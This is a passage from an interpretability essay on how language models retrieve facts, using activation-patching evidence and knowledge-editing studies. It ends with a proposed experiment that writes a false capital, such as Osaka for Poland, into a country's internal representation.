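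Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) faced the same ambiguity in *Mixing Mechanisms*, a study of how models retrieve information from a prompt. In the receiver prompt of their main example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the donor prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They replaced the receiver's state at the last token with the donor's and let the model continue.

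| What the patch might move | Answer in the receiver prompt |
| --- | --- |
| The position of the relevant clause (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |
| The finished answer, "pie" | pie |

The example separates the first two possibilities from each other and from the rest, but it can't distinguish a pointer from a finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the donor prompt so that Ann loves cod, a word that appears nowhere in the receiver prompt. A pointer to "cod" would then have no target, but a finished answer would still lead the model to output "cod".

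In Gemma 2 2B, patching the layer just before retrieval did not make the model output the word missing from its prompt, but patching the next layer did. The earlier state therefore contained a pointer to the answer, and the later state contained the answer. The result at the later layer also rules out the possibility that the model never outputs words that are missing from its prompt.

The same problem affects any test that uses Japan as the donor to make the model output Tokyo as the capital of Poland. The patch could carry either the answer "Tokyo" or a subject signal that makes a table with a two-part key return Japan's entry. For the country of a city, researchers could reduce the ambiguity by averaging the states of many Japanese cities, which would preserve what the cities share but weaken what distinguishes them. They can't do this for capitals, because only one country has Tokyo as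 its capital.

### Changing a fact in the weights

If someone edits a model's weights so that it names London as the capital of Poland, its answers to related questions should change too. The model should now say that the Thames flows through the Polish capital. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" for these changes and a test set for them called RippleEdits. It found that prominent editing methods often fail to produce them consistently.

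This may reflect the editing methods more than how the model recalls facts. An edit made with ROME may leave the old association in place. Feng and colleagues also found that a new fact can end up in layers too late for the next step to use.

Shi ran a more recent test of the same kind in 2026, using two-step questions. The models did worse on questions that depended on new facts than on those that depended on the original ones, so they seemed to process the two differently. But the original facts were also more familiar, because the models had learned them in pretraining. The gap also closed once Shi trained the models to represent the new answers in the usual form.

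Successful ripple effects wouldn't prove that a model has a shared operation, either, because a table with two-part keys can also chain its lookups. They would show that the edit did more than tie the word "London" to one wording of the question.

An edit can also change too much. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes these unwanted changes mainly to correlations between facts in the model's internal representations. If our edit also changed Poland's currency to the pound, it would probably have made the model's representation of Poland more like that of the United Kingdom in general. A useful test therefore needs some questions whose answers should change and some whose answers should stay the same.

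### A matched test of get_capital

Researchers can best test this by inserting a false capital into the model's internal representation of a country. If the prompt states the false capital, the model can copy it, and if researchers edit the model's weights instead, the effects depend on where the edit stores the fact.

1. Choose countries whose capitals the model names correctly in several wordings, and leave out names that give the answer away, such as Mexico. Use half of the countries to fit a linear map from the country's middle-layer state to the capital's output vector, and to choose the layer and the strength of the intervention. Keep the other half for the test.
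2. Write a prompt that names a test country but no city. In the country's state, replace the part that encodes the capital with its average over the first half of the countries. This removes the true capital, so that the true and false versions both have to be written in.
3. Use the map in reverse to write in a city. For Poland, use Warsaw, Tokyo and Osaka in separate runs. Choose cities with the same number of tokens and similar frequencies in the training data, and make the changes equally large.
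4. Ask for the capital in several wordings, then for the currency, language and continent, which should stay the same.
5. As controls, repeat the test with random changes of the same size and with changes based on the map for another relation.
6. Ablate the later heads and MLPs one at a time, and compare how much each one matters for the true and the false capitals.

Osaka plays the same role as "cod" in the binding study. It isn't the capital of any country, so a table of capitals can't return it.

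| City written into Poland's state | Prediction of a shared operation | Prediction of a two-part-key table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warsaw | Warsaw | Warsaw |
| Tokyo | Tokyo, with the other answers unchanged | Tokyo if the state now selects Japan's entry, probably with changes to other answers |
| Osaka | Osaka, with the other answers unchanged | A stored capital, such as Warsaw or Tokyo |

The result for Tokyo is less informative than it looks, because a table with a separate subject signal for each relation could also return Tokyo without changing Poland's currency or language.

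If the model answers "Osaka", the questions about currency and language are needed to check whether the change simply pushes "Osaka" into every answer. If the model answers "Osaka" only to questions about the capital, and the same heads and MLPs matter as for Warsaw, that would be strong evidence for a shared operation. A failure to answer "Osaka" would be harder to interpret, because a shared operation might recognise only the codes of real capitals, just as the capital matrix in the toy model has room for only four cities.
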